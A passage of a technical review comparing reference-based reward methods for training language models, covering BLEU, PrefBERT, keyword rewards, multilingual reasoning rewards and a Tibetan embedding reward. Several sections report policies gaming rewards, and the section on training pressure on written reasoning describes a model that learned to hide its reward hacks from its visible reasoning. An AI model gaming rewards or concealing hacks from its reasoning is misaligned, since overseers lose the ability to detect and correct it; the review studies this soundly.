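Chang and colleagues also varied the references while keeping BLEU as the reward and the same choice of 1,000 hard prompts. Qwen-7B averaged 45.3 when trained with the original TULU references, 42.4 with Claude's, 41.9 with those of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and 34.6 with Gemini's, which is no real improvement on the untrained model. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens and the policy could write only 512, so it often couldn't avoid BLEU's brevity penalty. A reference evidently has to be both a good answer and one the policy can imitate.

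The choice of measure mattered far less than the choice of reference, at least in this setting. BERTScore compares the embedding of each token in one text with the closest match in the other, so it can match synonyms. With the same five references per prompt, training on BERTScore or BLEU gave an average of 44.2, and training on a mixture of BLEU and ROUGE gave 41.6.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger role for the measure. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts, and the policies first trained on these references with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each policy then wrote five answers per prompt, a scorer picked the best and the worst, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) made the best more likely relative to the worst. Only the scorer changed between runs.

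Llama-3-8B had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 53.9% after SFT. Further training raised it to 56.4% with ROUGE as the reward, 58.8% with BERTScore and 73.9% with a reward model. Using the policy itself as an LLM judge gave 67.5%, and giving the judge the reference raised this to 73.1%, far above the results with ROUGE and BERTScore.

The two studies' starting points may explain the difference between them. Many of a base model's failures are obvious. When Chang and colleagues asked for newspaper headlines about bio-energy, untrained Qwen produced a programming exercise about fruit. Any comparison with a reference will detect a failure like that. After SFT on the references, all five answers probably resemble the reference in topic and format, and word overlap measures the remaining differences poorly.

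Comparing answers with a reference can also delay gaming of a learned reward. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic conversation, a reward model that scored each answer in isolation led to reward gaming after about 3,000 training samples. When the reward model instead estimated the chance that an answer was better than a fixed reference, gaming began at about 4,000 samples.

### A small scorer trained on ratings

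*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view of overlap, even though Yapei Chang is an author of both papers. It argues that ROUGE and BERTScore track human judgement poorly on long answers. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) had already found that every automatic metric it tested agreed with human choices much less often than people agreed with each other, and that always preferring the longer answer was a strong competitor to these metrics.

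Their alternative, PrefBERT, is a network with 150 million parameters that takes the reference and the answer together as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It learned from 19,000 such pairs, each with a quality rating s from 1 to 5. Training converts the rating to (s − 1)/4, so a 4 becomes 0.75, and minimises the squared difference between this target and the network's score. PrefBERT can therefore learn to penalise one wrong word more than ten harmless substitutions. Unlike BLEU, it needs rated examples.

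Li and colleagues used GRPO to train two small Qwen models that already followed instructions. The prompts and references came from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, from Alpaca (instructions answered by an older OpenAI model) and from LongForm (web documents paired with invented instructions). GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were:

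| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Human ratings of 4 or 5 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 38% | 194 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 13% | 146 |
| GRPO, ROUGE | 3.37 | 3.31 | 42% | 182 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41% | 180 |
| GRPO, reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 32% | 710 |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51% | 258 |

The reward model failed most clearly. By step 60, the policy trained with it was writing answers that filled the 1,024-token limit. GPT-4 rated these answers highest in the table, but human raters put them second to last.

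The size of PrefBERT's advantage over ROUGE is less clear. The gap is large in GPT-4's evaluation but only 0.05 in the overall human ratings. The human results also contain an error, because PrefBERT's ratings on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, which can't average to the reported 3.36. If the figures for each dataset are right, its lead is about 0.35.

### Do the two papers conflict?

The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because BERTScore worked well as a reward in Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiments and badly in Li and colleagues' PrefBERT experiments, which didn't include BLEU. The two papers also used different starting models and references. Chang and colleagues taught base models to follow instructions, using reasonably good reference answers and only the hardest prompts. Li and colleagues tried to improve models that could already follow instructions, and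 many of their references were casual Reddit posts.

The smaller Qwen model shows what can happen when the references are worse than the policy's own answers. Training with BERTScore cut its GPT-4 rating from 3.61 to 2.34 on the Reddit questions, but only from 3.44 to 3.05 on Alpaca. The 3-billion-parameter model lost about 0.1 on both, so the pattern is not consistent. Still, rewarding closeness to the reference is a bad idea if the policy writes better answers, and a more accurate measure of closeness won't fix that. PrefBERT improved the models with the same references, perhaps because it had learned from the ratings in its training data to score good answers highly even when they differ from the reference.

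So the papers mostly describe different situations. Rewarding word overlap can bring a weak model up towards the standard of decent references, but it seems to offer little to a model that already meets that standard.

### Scoring selected parts of the reference

BLEU gives "however" the same weight as the name of the right drug. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, kept the idea of matching words but chose which words to match. Their method, RLVRR, uses GPT-4o-mini to list the key points an answer should cover and then to pick out the words in the reference that express each one. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference. For each key point, the content score is

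length of longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

A common subsequence is a series of keywords that occur in the same order in both texts, possibly with others in between. If the reference has the keywords flour, yeast and oven, and the output has yeast, flour and oven, the longest common subsequence has two words and the score is 2/3. An output that has all three in order and then repeats "oven" three times scores 3/6. The content reward averages these scores over the key points.

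GPT-4o-mini also writes short programs that check features of style such as length and formatting, and gives each a weight. The final reward is the average of content and style. Jiang and colleagues trained base models on 10,000 prompts and averaged five instruction-following benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| SFT, same prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
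| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

BLEU again improves a lot on the base model, but this time it is clearly worse than both SFT and the reward model. The prompts were a random sample rather than the hard ones used in Chang and colleagues' full method, so this does not test that method. Their own results fell by nearly five points when they chose prompts at random.

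RLVRR beats BLEU by seven or eight points. It used three references per prompt, but with only one it still averaged 30.7 on the smaller model, so the gain comes mainly from what it compares rather than from the extra references. Choosing the keywords at random lowered the average to 27.0, and removing the style checks lowered it to 28.3. The style checks may also help with instructions that a program can verify, where RLSR's cosine reward was weak. On IFEval, which tests such instructions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 37.7 with RLVRR and 29.2 with BLEU.

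A keyword-matching reward is easy to game if its formula is poorly chosen. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the subsequence score with the percentage of keywords present, the policy wrote very long answers that packed in as many keywords as possible, and the average fell to 17.8, about the same as with no content reward (18.1).

Neither method saves much computing time during training. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU can score an answer 48 times as fast as a reward model, but generating the answers takes most of the time. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, a training step took 122 seconds with either BLEU or RLVRR and 132 with the reward model. Not having to collect preference labels saves more, though RLVRR needs a capable language model to write the references and decide what matters in them. Using Llama-3-70B for this instead of GPT-4o-mini lowered the smaller model's average from 31.1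 to 28.9.

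## Comparing reasoning in many languages with a reference solution

A Swahili solution shares almost no words with an English reference except the numbers, so BLEU is of little use for comparing them, but an encoder can in principle compare them. Hwang, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) used one in *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* to score a model's reasoning in ten languages against English reference solutions.

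Reasoning here means the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Models tuned on English reasoning often switch to English even when the question is in another language, so a user who reads only Swahili can't check the working. Hwang and colleagues designed M2A (multi-scale multilingual alignment) to prevent this.

The training data started as 1,000 difficult mathematics questions with worked solutions. Google Translate translated each question, but not its solution, into another language. The model answered the translated question, and the encoder mT5 compared its reasoning with the original solution, so the method needed no solutions in the new language. Alongside this reinforcement learning, the model learned the original English solutions by SFT.

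The reward adds up three terms, one for the whole text, one for individual sentences and one for the language. None of them checks whether the final answer is right. (MAPO, another method for multilingual reasoning, instead scores how well the reasoning translates into English.)

### Why plain cosine similarity rewards copying

An exact copy of the reference has a cosine of 1, the maximum, so under a plain cosine reward, a model can get the highest score on a Swahili question by copying the English solution word for word. There is a real risk of this when the model is also learning those English solutions by SFT.

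The choice of encoder may make it worse. mT5 was trained to fill gaps in web text in about a hundred languages, which doesn't directly teach it to give translations similar embeddings. Janeiro and colleagues' retrieval tests showed that encoders that accept many languages can align them badly. An English output could therefore outscore an equally good Swahili one just because it is in English.

Hwang and colleagues' answer is to subtract a second cosine. They shuffle the output and the reference with the same permutation (presumably of their words, though the paper doesn't specify), embed the shuffled texts and compute

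r_context = max(cos(output, reference) − cos(shuffled output, shuffled reference) + α, 0)

where the margin α is 1. Suppose a Swahili solution has a cosine of 0.85 with the reference, and the shuffled versions have a cosine of 0.70. The reward is 0.85 − 0.70 + 1 = 1.15. If the model copies the reference exactly, the shuffled texts are identical too, and the reward is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.00. Copying now scores less than the Swahili attempt.

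The term rewards similarity that disappears when the words are out of order. An unrelated text with cosines of 0.40 and 0.40 therefore gets 1.00, the same as the exact copy. A solution with cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 gets 1.05, while one further from the reference, with cosines of 0.70 and 0.40, gets 1.30. The term also does not reward or penalize the language of a solution. An English paraphrase of the reference with cosines of 0.95 and 0.80 would tie with the Swahili solution at 1.15.

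The language check deals with that directly. A language identifier labels the whole output, and the model gets 1 point if the label matches the language of the question and 0 otherwise. (Zhang and colleagues' Tibetan reward has a comparable rule based on script.) One point is a large difference, since outputs probably differ by a few tenths on the other two terms. The check tolerates small slips. In the paper's sample of M2A's Russian, the solution opens with "Okay", like the English ones, and then continues in Russian.

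### Matching sentence by sentence

A single embedding of a long solution can hide one bad step. The second similarity term therefore splits both texts into sentences and scores each pair with the formula above. It then matches every output sentence to a reference sentence, choosing the matches that give the highest total score without going backwards through the reference.

Suppose the output has two sentences and the reference has three, with these scores:

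| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Output 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.02 |

The best allowed matching pairs the first sentence with reference 1 and the second with reference 2. This gives a total of 2.30 and an average of 1.15, which is the reward. The first sentence fits reference 3 best and the second fits reference 2 best, but that matching isn't allowed because it goes backwards through the references.

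Trying every matching would take too long for real solutions, so the method uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller versions of the problem. Let B(i, j) be the best total for the first i output sentences using only the first j reference sentences. Either sentence i doesn't use reference j, or it does, so

B(i, j) = max[ B(i, j − 1), B(i − 1, j) + C(i, j) ]

where C(i, j) is the score for that pair. Filling in the table takes one step per pair of sentences.

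The matching formula lets several output sentences match the same reference sentence and doesn't penalize skipped reference sentences. A model could write one good sentence and stop, or repeat it ten times, and get the same average. BLEU's brevity penalty and limit on repeats are designed to prevent this. The whole-text term should catch some of these cases, but how many depends on the encoder.

### Results in mathematics

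Hwang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems in English, and on MGSM, which has the same kind of problem in ten other languages. They point out that the usual MGSM score counts an answer as correct even if the model reasoned in the wrong language. Their joint accuracy counts only problems where the answer is right and the reasoning is in the language of the question.

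| Training | GSM8K accuracy | MGSM accuracy | MGSM, right language | MGSM, joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 58.7 | 99.0 | 58.1 |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 80.4 | 58.8 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| SFT, English solutions | 87.2 | 66.7 | 31.0 | 21.9 |
| SFT, translated solutions | 84.3 | 45.2 | 99.7 | 45.0 |
| M2A | 87.3 | 59.0 | 97.8 | 58.1 |

SFT on English solutions makes the model better at mathematics but badly weakens its tendency to reason in the user's language. M2A keeps the improvement in English without this damage. However, its joint accuracy of 58.1 is the same as the model's before training, so the paper's "large gains" in joint accuracy are relative to SFT.

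Large gains and losses in individual languages also nearly cancel out in the average. M2A raised joint accuracy in Russian from 65.6 to 80.4, in Chinese from 69.2 to 78.3 and in French from 62.4 to 71.2, with small increases in German, Spanish and Japanese. It lowered accuracy in Swahili from 14.0 to 2.7, in Telugu from 29.6 to 14.9, in Bengali from 61.2 to 53.2 and in Thai from 68.8 to 66.0. The six languages that improved gained 37.4 points in total, and the other four lost 36.8. The losses in Swahili and Thai are a poor result because the paper's abstract singles out those languages as needing help.

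For example, the model trained by SFT on English solutions solved 18.6% of the Swahili problems, always by reasoning in English. M2A shifted the reasoning into Swahili, which the model writes badly, and accuracy fell to 3.7%, even with correct answers counted regardless of language. The reward would not have counteracted this, because Swahili text on the right topic can score well on all three terms even if its arithmetic is wrong.

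The comparison with SFT may also be unfair. The appendix lists five passes through the data in batches of eight for SFT, which would be about 625 updates on 1,000 questions. It limits M2A to 10 steps because of limited computing resources, but doesn't specify whether this limit also applies to the SFT part of M2A. If it does, M2A may have kept its languages partly because it was trained on far fewer English solutions. An SFT run stopped after 10 steps would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

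### What each part of the reward adds

Hwang and colleagues' ablation, which leaves out parts of the reward, suggests that most of M2A's gain over SFT comes from the language check. With the check alone, joint accuracy on MGSM is 53.8, compared with 21.9 for SFT. Adding the whole-text similarity term raises it to 57.5, and the sentence term raises it to 58.1. The check therefore accounts for 31.9 of the 36.2 points between M2A and SFT, assuming both models had comparable amounts of SFT.

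The similarity terms still seem to help. They raise plain accuracy on MGSM from 54.2 to 59.0, and this gain can't come from the language check, because every version includes it. But they only return the model's accuracy to its starting level.

The margin seems to add little. The cut-off at zero applies only if the shuffled cosine exceeds the ordinary one by more than 1. This requires a negative cosine, which is rare between texts on the same topic. In practice, the reward is therefore 1 plus the difference between the cosines, and the 1 cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. In the sentence term, the margin likewise adds 1 to every pair, which leaves the best matching unchanged.

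Hwang and colleagues adapted the margin from a loss function for face recognition, where training stops pushing two examples apart once the gap between them is wide enough. In M2A, the cut-off instead affects only very bad outputs, so above it the reward keeps rising as outputs improve.

Even so, the paper reports better results with the margin than with shuffled negatives alone. This may be because the version without a margin kept the cut-off. Every output whose shuffled cosine was higher than its ordinary one would then get a reward of zero, and GRPO couldn't rank these outputs against each other. In that case, the margin would help by disabling the cut-off. If there was no cut-off, the two rewards are equivalent under GRPO, and the difference must come from chance or an implementation detail.

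The results don't settle which formula is better. One alternative scored 57.4 in joint accuracy on MGSM, only 0.7 points below the full method with the margin formula, but trailed it by 3.7 points on GSM8K. The alternative kept to the right language more often (99.6% against 97.8%), although the paper describes the margin version as best on every metric.

The size of the reward hardly mattered in these runs because the model wrote only two outputs per question, so one had an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close their scores were. Hwang and colleagues then multiplied the GRPO loss by 0.01 before adding it to the SFT loss.

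### Factual questions

For a test outside mathematics, Hwang and colleagues built GeoFact-X, a set of 3,000 questions about the United States, India, Japan, Kenya and Thailand, with versions in English, Hindi, Japanese, Swahili and Thai. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions, the answers and the reference reasoning. Native or highly proficient speakers checked the test questions. Unlike the mathematics data, the training set has reference reasoning in all five languages.

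Accuracy here means matching one of the accepted answers. For the reasoning score, an LLM judge compares the model's reasoning with the reference, and reasoning in the wrong language gets zero. The last column covers questions asked in the language associated with the country they are about, such as a question about Kenya in Swahili.

| Training | Reasoning score | Answer accuracy | Accuracy, matching language and country |
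|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 26.2 | 33.7 |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 45.6 | 32.1 | 37.6 |
| SFT | 47.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 |
| M2A | 48.5 | 32.0 | 41.3 |
| M2A, questions translated only into Thai | 50.1 | 32.2 | 39.9 |

M2A outperforms both the untrained model and SFT here. It also matches GRPO's accuracy without a reward for correct answers. The reference reasoning leads to the right answer, so rewarding closeness to it probably rewards correct answers indirectly.

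The gain in the reasoning score is doubtful, though. The judge compares outputs with the same kind of Gemini-written reasoning that M2A was trained to resemble, which favors M2A. The reported figures are also inconsistent. M2A leads SFT by 0.8 in the table, but by no more than 0.5 in any of the 25 combinations of language and country in the paper's breakdown, so the average lead can't be 0.8.

Rewarding only correct answers lowered the reasoning score in Swahili from about 40 to 34, averaged over the five countries, while SFT and M2A both raised it to about 48. Asked in Swahili where Lewis and Clark's expedition began, the model trained with this reward produced repetitive nonsense. The SFT model wrote fluently that Meriwether Lewis was a woman and Theodore Roosevelt's vice president, and answered Washington, D.C. M2A correctly answered St. Louis.

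### Rewarding the language when the answer can be checked

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so a reference solution isn't necessary. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles and mathematics in 11 languages, without comparing the models' output to a reference text. A correct answer earned 1 point. Only correct answers could earn an extra half point for format and another half point for reasoning in a chosen language, either English or the language of the question.

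English reasoning did slightly better, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points on languages seen in training, depending on the model. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. M2A also lost the most in those first three languages, so part of that loss may be a general effect of reasoning in a language the model knows less well.

The true loss from native-language reasoning may be larger than these averages suggest. GRPO can't reinforce a language that the model never uses, so Dobler and colleagues rewarded native-language reasoning only where at least 2.5% of the model's initial outputs used that language, which left out many of the harder cases.

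Giving the language bonus only for correct answers is an important difference from M2A, which gives the full point to wrong answers too. Dobler and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments with low-resource languages, training sometimes collapsed or the model learned the format at the expense of the task. Their final setup avoided both problems.

The training sometimes lowered mathematics scores. When gemma-3-1b-it trained on Swahili questions with a reward for Swahili reasoning, its average score on easy mathematics across languages fell well below its starting level. The score rose when the reward was for English reasoning instead. Even with English reasoning, Qwen3-4B lost 15.7 points on hard mathematics in the language it had trained on and 20.7 points in the others, averaged over separate runs in each of the 11 languages. Its easy mathematics improved slightly. Training on English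 questions mostly prevented the losses on hard mathematics. Dobler and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not use a KL penalty, which might have reduced the losses.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Hwang and colleagues want models to reason in the user's language partly so that the user can verify the answer. That works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached the answer, and rewarding the text of the reasoning could weaken that connection.

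Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, provides evidence of this kind of effect in a different setting. It describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This was a small run and not part of any production model, but the comparison is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning taught the model to mention its hacks less often.

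Hwang and colleagues did not test M2A for hidden shortcuts, so any connection is an inference. But the sentence term could encourage them. Suppose a model writes "I can't work this out, so I'll guess the most common answer." A worked solution is unlikely to contain anything similar, so the sentence would probably match poorly and lower the average. Deleting it would raise the reward, even if the model still guessed. With only 10 steps and a weight of 0.01 in the mathematics runs, this pressure was probably too weak to have much effect, but a longer run with a larger weight could have more.

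A reward for language alone should carry less of this risk, since "I'll guess" in Swahili gets the same reward as any other Swahili sentence. But it could still make the written reasoning differ from the process behind it. Hwang and colleagues cite Schut and colleagues (2025), who found that multilingual models often carry out intermediate steps internally in English. If so, Swahili reasoning may be partly a translation of work done in another form, and a user would need evidence beyond the text to know how faithful it is.

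## An embedding reward built for Tibetan

M2A used an encoder that had never been trained to place translations close together. Zhang and colleagues first fixed that problem for Tibetan and Chinese by building an encoder for the two languages. They then froze the encoder and used it to reward a model's Tibetan output, hoping to avoid the damage that SFT can do to a model's other abilities.

### An encoder that can read Tibetan

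Some multilingual encoders can't process Tibetan. In *CINO*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022) give the example of XLM-R, which handles about 100 languages but had no Tibetan in its training text. Its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the network reads, doesn't recognise the script. Yang and colleagues added Tibetan tokens and trained the extended network, CINO, to fill in missing words in eight languages of China.

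This taught CINO to read Tibetan, but the training text contained no translations, so CINO was not directly trained to match Tibetan sentences with Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained it further on Chinese-Tibetan sentence pairs, using the contrastive method behind LaBSE. They report that sentences closer in meaning had higher cosine similarity on a small set of test pairs, but they give no figures.

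The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. The team trained it with two passes of SFT on the first 5,000 examples, then one pass of GRPO on the remaining data, with eight outputs per prompt. For comparison, they trained another copy with SFT alone, using three passes over all the data. Every run used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

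### A threshold and a language bonus

Let s be the cosine similarity between the output and the reference answer. The similarity reward is

R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

where τ is a threshold. The language check, R_lang, uses the script of the output. It is 1 if the output is consistently in the required language and 0 if it mixes languages. The total is

R = 1.5 × R_sim + 1.0 × R_lang

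Zhang and colleagues describe τ as the minimum adequate similarity that the model reaches after the first round of SFT, but they don't give its value. Average similarity at that stage was 0.56 in translation, so 0.6 is a reasonable assumption for an example:

| Output | Cosine | R_sim | R_lang | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Tibetan and Chinese | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Tibetan, at the threshold | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
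| Mixed Tibetan and Chinese | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Tibetan | 0.80 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |

The paper calls the language check a hard constraint, but the formula makes it a bonus. A mixed output with perfect similarity gets 1.5, more than any Tibetan output gets with a cosine below about 0.73. The assumed threshold doesn't affect the 1.5 or the 1.0 that a Tibetan output gets at the threshold.

This could matter when the model doesn't know a Tibetan word and writes the Chinese one instead. If the encoder works as intended, the Chinese word lowers the similarity only slightly, so the output could outscore a fully Tibetan sentence that gets the meaning wrong. To make the check a real constraint, the formula would have to multiply by it. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that trains a model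 to write Thai, does this.

The threshold has no effect when all eight outputs are in Tibetan and above it, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the rescaling and the advantages are the same as with plain cosines. Tibetan outputs below the threshold all score 1.0, which stops GRPO from magnifying tiny differences between bad outputs. Zhang and colleagues give this as the threshold's purpose. But when all eight outputs are in Tibetan and below the threshold, the model learns nothing from the prompt. With a threshold near the model's initial average, this may have happened often early in training.

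*MERIT* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly named but different method, a "semantic alignment reward", to train a model to rate translations as an expert would. This reward compares two quality scores and involves no reference text.

### Translation

The translation data came from an internal collection of Tibetan-Chinese sentence pairs, many of them descriptions of pictures. GRPO training used about 90,000 pairs. In the table, BLEU measures word overlap for translation, and ROUGE measures it for headlines. Chinese reading is the average score on CMRC, a test of answering questions about Chinese passages. GPT-5.2 was the LLM judge, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

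| Task and training | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Preferred by judge | Chinese reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, first SFT only | 0.40 | 0.56 | not tested | not reported |
| Translation, first SFT then GRPO | 0.45 | 0.72 | 33.5% | 46.97 |
| Translation, SFT on all data | 0.60 | 0.83 | 59.2% | 41.82 |
| Headlines, first SFT only | 0.22 | 0.58 | not tested | not reported |
| Headlines, first SFT then GRPO | 0.25 | 0.64 | 51.2% | 45.10 |
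| Headlines, SFT on all data | 0.31 | 0.65 | 35.1% | 44.20 |

The embedding reward improved translation, raising BLEU from 0.40 to 0.45 even though BLEU was not part of the reward. But SFT on all the data was much better, both on BLEU and according to the judge. Zhang and colleagues call the GRPO model's quality competitive, but that description is generous because the model lost nearly twice as often as it won.

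The paper argues that SFT gets a high BLEU score by copying the style of the references, whereas the embedding reward allows other wordings. But SFT also has a higher embedding similarity, 0.83 compared with 0.72 for the model trained with the embedding reward. Since the encoder is meant to ignore wording, copying style probably isn't the whole explanation.

This result is odder still if the similarity column comes from the encoder that supplied the reward. It probably does, because the adapted CINO is the only encoder Zhang and colleagues describe, though they don't name the one they used for evaluation. In that case, a model trained to raise this score scored lower on it than a model trained to imitate. GRPO may have changed the model too little, since it made one pass at a learning rate of 0.0000005, while SFT made three at 0.00002, a rate 40 times as high. GRPO, unlike SFT, also can't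 teach the model Tibetan words that it never produces.

If the reward encoder were used for evaluation, GRPO's rise from 0.56 to 0.72 would also be weak evidence of better translation, since the model could have learned to raise that encoder's scores without translating better. For this reason, Su and colleagues warn against relying on the training reward as the main measure.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether what the models learned from translation would carry over to headlines, giving each translation model 1,000 headline examples. The GRPO model reached a similarity of 0.569 and the SFT model 0.546, while their ROUGE scores were nearly the same (0.192 and 0.194). Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's learning transfers better. The results do show that SFT's large lead in translation mostly disappeared on a new task, but GRPO's lead is small and appears only in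 similarity, which probably favours it.

### Headlines

The reference headlines came from *CMHG* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025), which collected 100,000 Tibetan web pages, about two thirds of them government documents, and used each page's title as the headline for its text. Native speakers checked a separate evaluation set of about 3,000 examples, but nobody checked the training titles. Qwen's tokenizer splits Tibetan into many small pieces, so Zhang and colleagues dropped every example longer than 1,024 tokens, leaving 16,449 for training and 621 for testing.

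The argument about wording is more convincing here. SFT scores much higher on word overlap, but the two models are almost level on similarity (0.65 and 0.64), as we would expect if GRPO had expressed the same content in different words. The judge, which was given the article but not the reference, preferred GRPO's headline in 51.2% of comparisons and SFT's in 35.1%. If it judged all 621 test articles, GRPO won about 318 comparisons and SFT about 218, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

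The method probably does better on headlines because an article has many possible headlines, and the reference, the title of a government web page, may not be an especially good one. A caption has fairly few correct translations, so imitating the reference is a good way to learn them.

However, the embedding reward may not be why the judge preferred the GRPO model. That model was trained on only 5,000 titles during SFT, while the SFT model was trained on all 16,449 for three passes. If imitating page titles makes headlines worse, the lightly trained model might have beaten the SFT model even before GRPO, but Zhang and colleagues didn't have the judge compare those two.

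It's also unclear how well GPT-5.2 judges Tibetan. Zhang and colleagues describe the GRPO headlines as "more human-preferred", but no people evaluated them. Su and colleagues chose an encoder for their own Tibetan reward because they knew of no language model reliable enough in Tibetan to adapt for scoring. GPT-5.2 may be good enough to judge the headlines, but neither paper compares its judgments with those of Tibetan readers.

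### Does the embedding reward prevent forgetting?

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. Zhang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and claim in their title to achieve language expansion without it. The main evidence is the Chinese reading test after translation training, on which the GRPO model scored 46.97 and the SFT model 41.82.

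They don't report what Qwen3-4B scored before training, so this test can't show that the tax is zero, and another of their measurements shows that it isn't. They recorded how much probability each model gives to the actual text of the Chinese passages. The average loss per token was 2.61 before training, 2.85 after GRPO and 3.25 after SFT, which means the typical token became about a fifth less likely after GRPO and nearly half less likely after SFT. GRPO's model was damaged much less, though some or all of that damage may have come from the 5,000 examples of SFT it was trained on before GRPO.

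Some of the difference on the reading test may come from the form of the answers. CMRC's average is normally the mean of exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping text. If Zhang and colleagues calculated it that way, exact match was 28.2 for GRPO and 20.7 for SFT, while F1 was 65.8 and 63.0. A model that finds the right passage but adds a few words gets no credit for exact match but loses only a little F1. So the SFT model may still understand Chinese nearly as well but have become worse at giving the exact answer.

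The embedding reward also may not explain what the GRPO model retained. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with SFT on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Their GRPO reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty, yet GRPO preserved earlier abilities better than SFT at equal performance on the new task. They trained dozens of models with different settings, so the result doesn't depend on one unlucky SFT run.

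Like Lambert, they credit training on the model's own outputs, which keeps the model close to what it already does. They found that forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, SFT on the correct labels that required the least change to the model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements are a weak test of this explanation, because they measured divergence on Chinese passages instead of the Tibetan task. Average divergence on those passages was almost equal, at 0.041 for GRPO and 0.040 for SFT, although GRPO had fewer large shifts. Divergence also may not be the whole explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning that kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model, even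 though its outputs diverged more.

A more basic objection is that SFT may forget less with better settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. A gentler setting scored 1 point lower on tool use but 9 points higher on the tests of earlier abilities. They also revisited an experiment from *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which had found that SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and forgot almost nothing. Most of the forgetting they saw elsewhere was on tests where the model has to write an answer, as it does on CMRC.

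Zhang and colleagues report only one learning rate for SFT. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for LoRA training, so it may not carry over to the Tibetan models. But the Tibetan results suggest that the amount of SFT matters. Three passes over about 95,000 translation pairs in batches of 32 take roughly 8,900 updates, while training on the headline data takes about 1,500. After the shorter headline run, SFT trailed GRPO by only 0.9 points on Chinese reading, and its F1 was slightly higher.

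The SFT translation model also gained far more BLEU than the GRPO model, so it would be fairer to stop SFT when it reaches GRPO's 0.45 and then compare the two models' Chinese reading. Without that comparison, the experiment shows only that this GRPO run learned less and forgot less than SFT.

### What the reward ablation leaves out

Zhang and colleagues compared four rewards on the translation task, reporting only embedding similarity for each:

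| Reward | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|
| Embedding and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.231 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language check is necessary, and they report that models often mixed Tibetan and Chinese without it. But the only run in the table without the check also used BLEU, which they found harmful, so the table doesn't show how the embedding reward behaves on its own.

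The last row is also strange because the model trained without the check had a similarity of 0.231, far below the 0.56 it had before GRPO. Mixing languages should lower similarity only slightly, so the model should have scored high if the same encoder produced this column. Either the evaluation used a different encoder, or this run broke down without exploiting the reward. An embedding-only run that also reported the share of mixed outputs would help distinguish these explanations.

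Measuring similarity also favours the winning reward, which trains the model to increase it. BLEU scores or judge preferences for the same four models would be a better test. A Chinese reading score for the run with BLEU and the language check would be especially useful. If that model had kept its Chinese equally well, the reason would be GRPO and its settings, not the embeddings.

The team also tried adding a reward for length. It didn't improve the translations and lowered Chinese reading by about 2 points.

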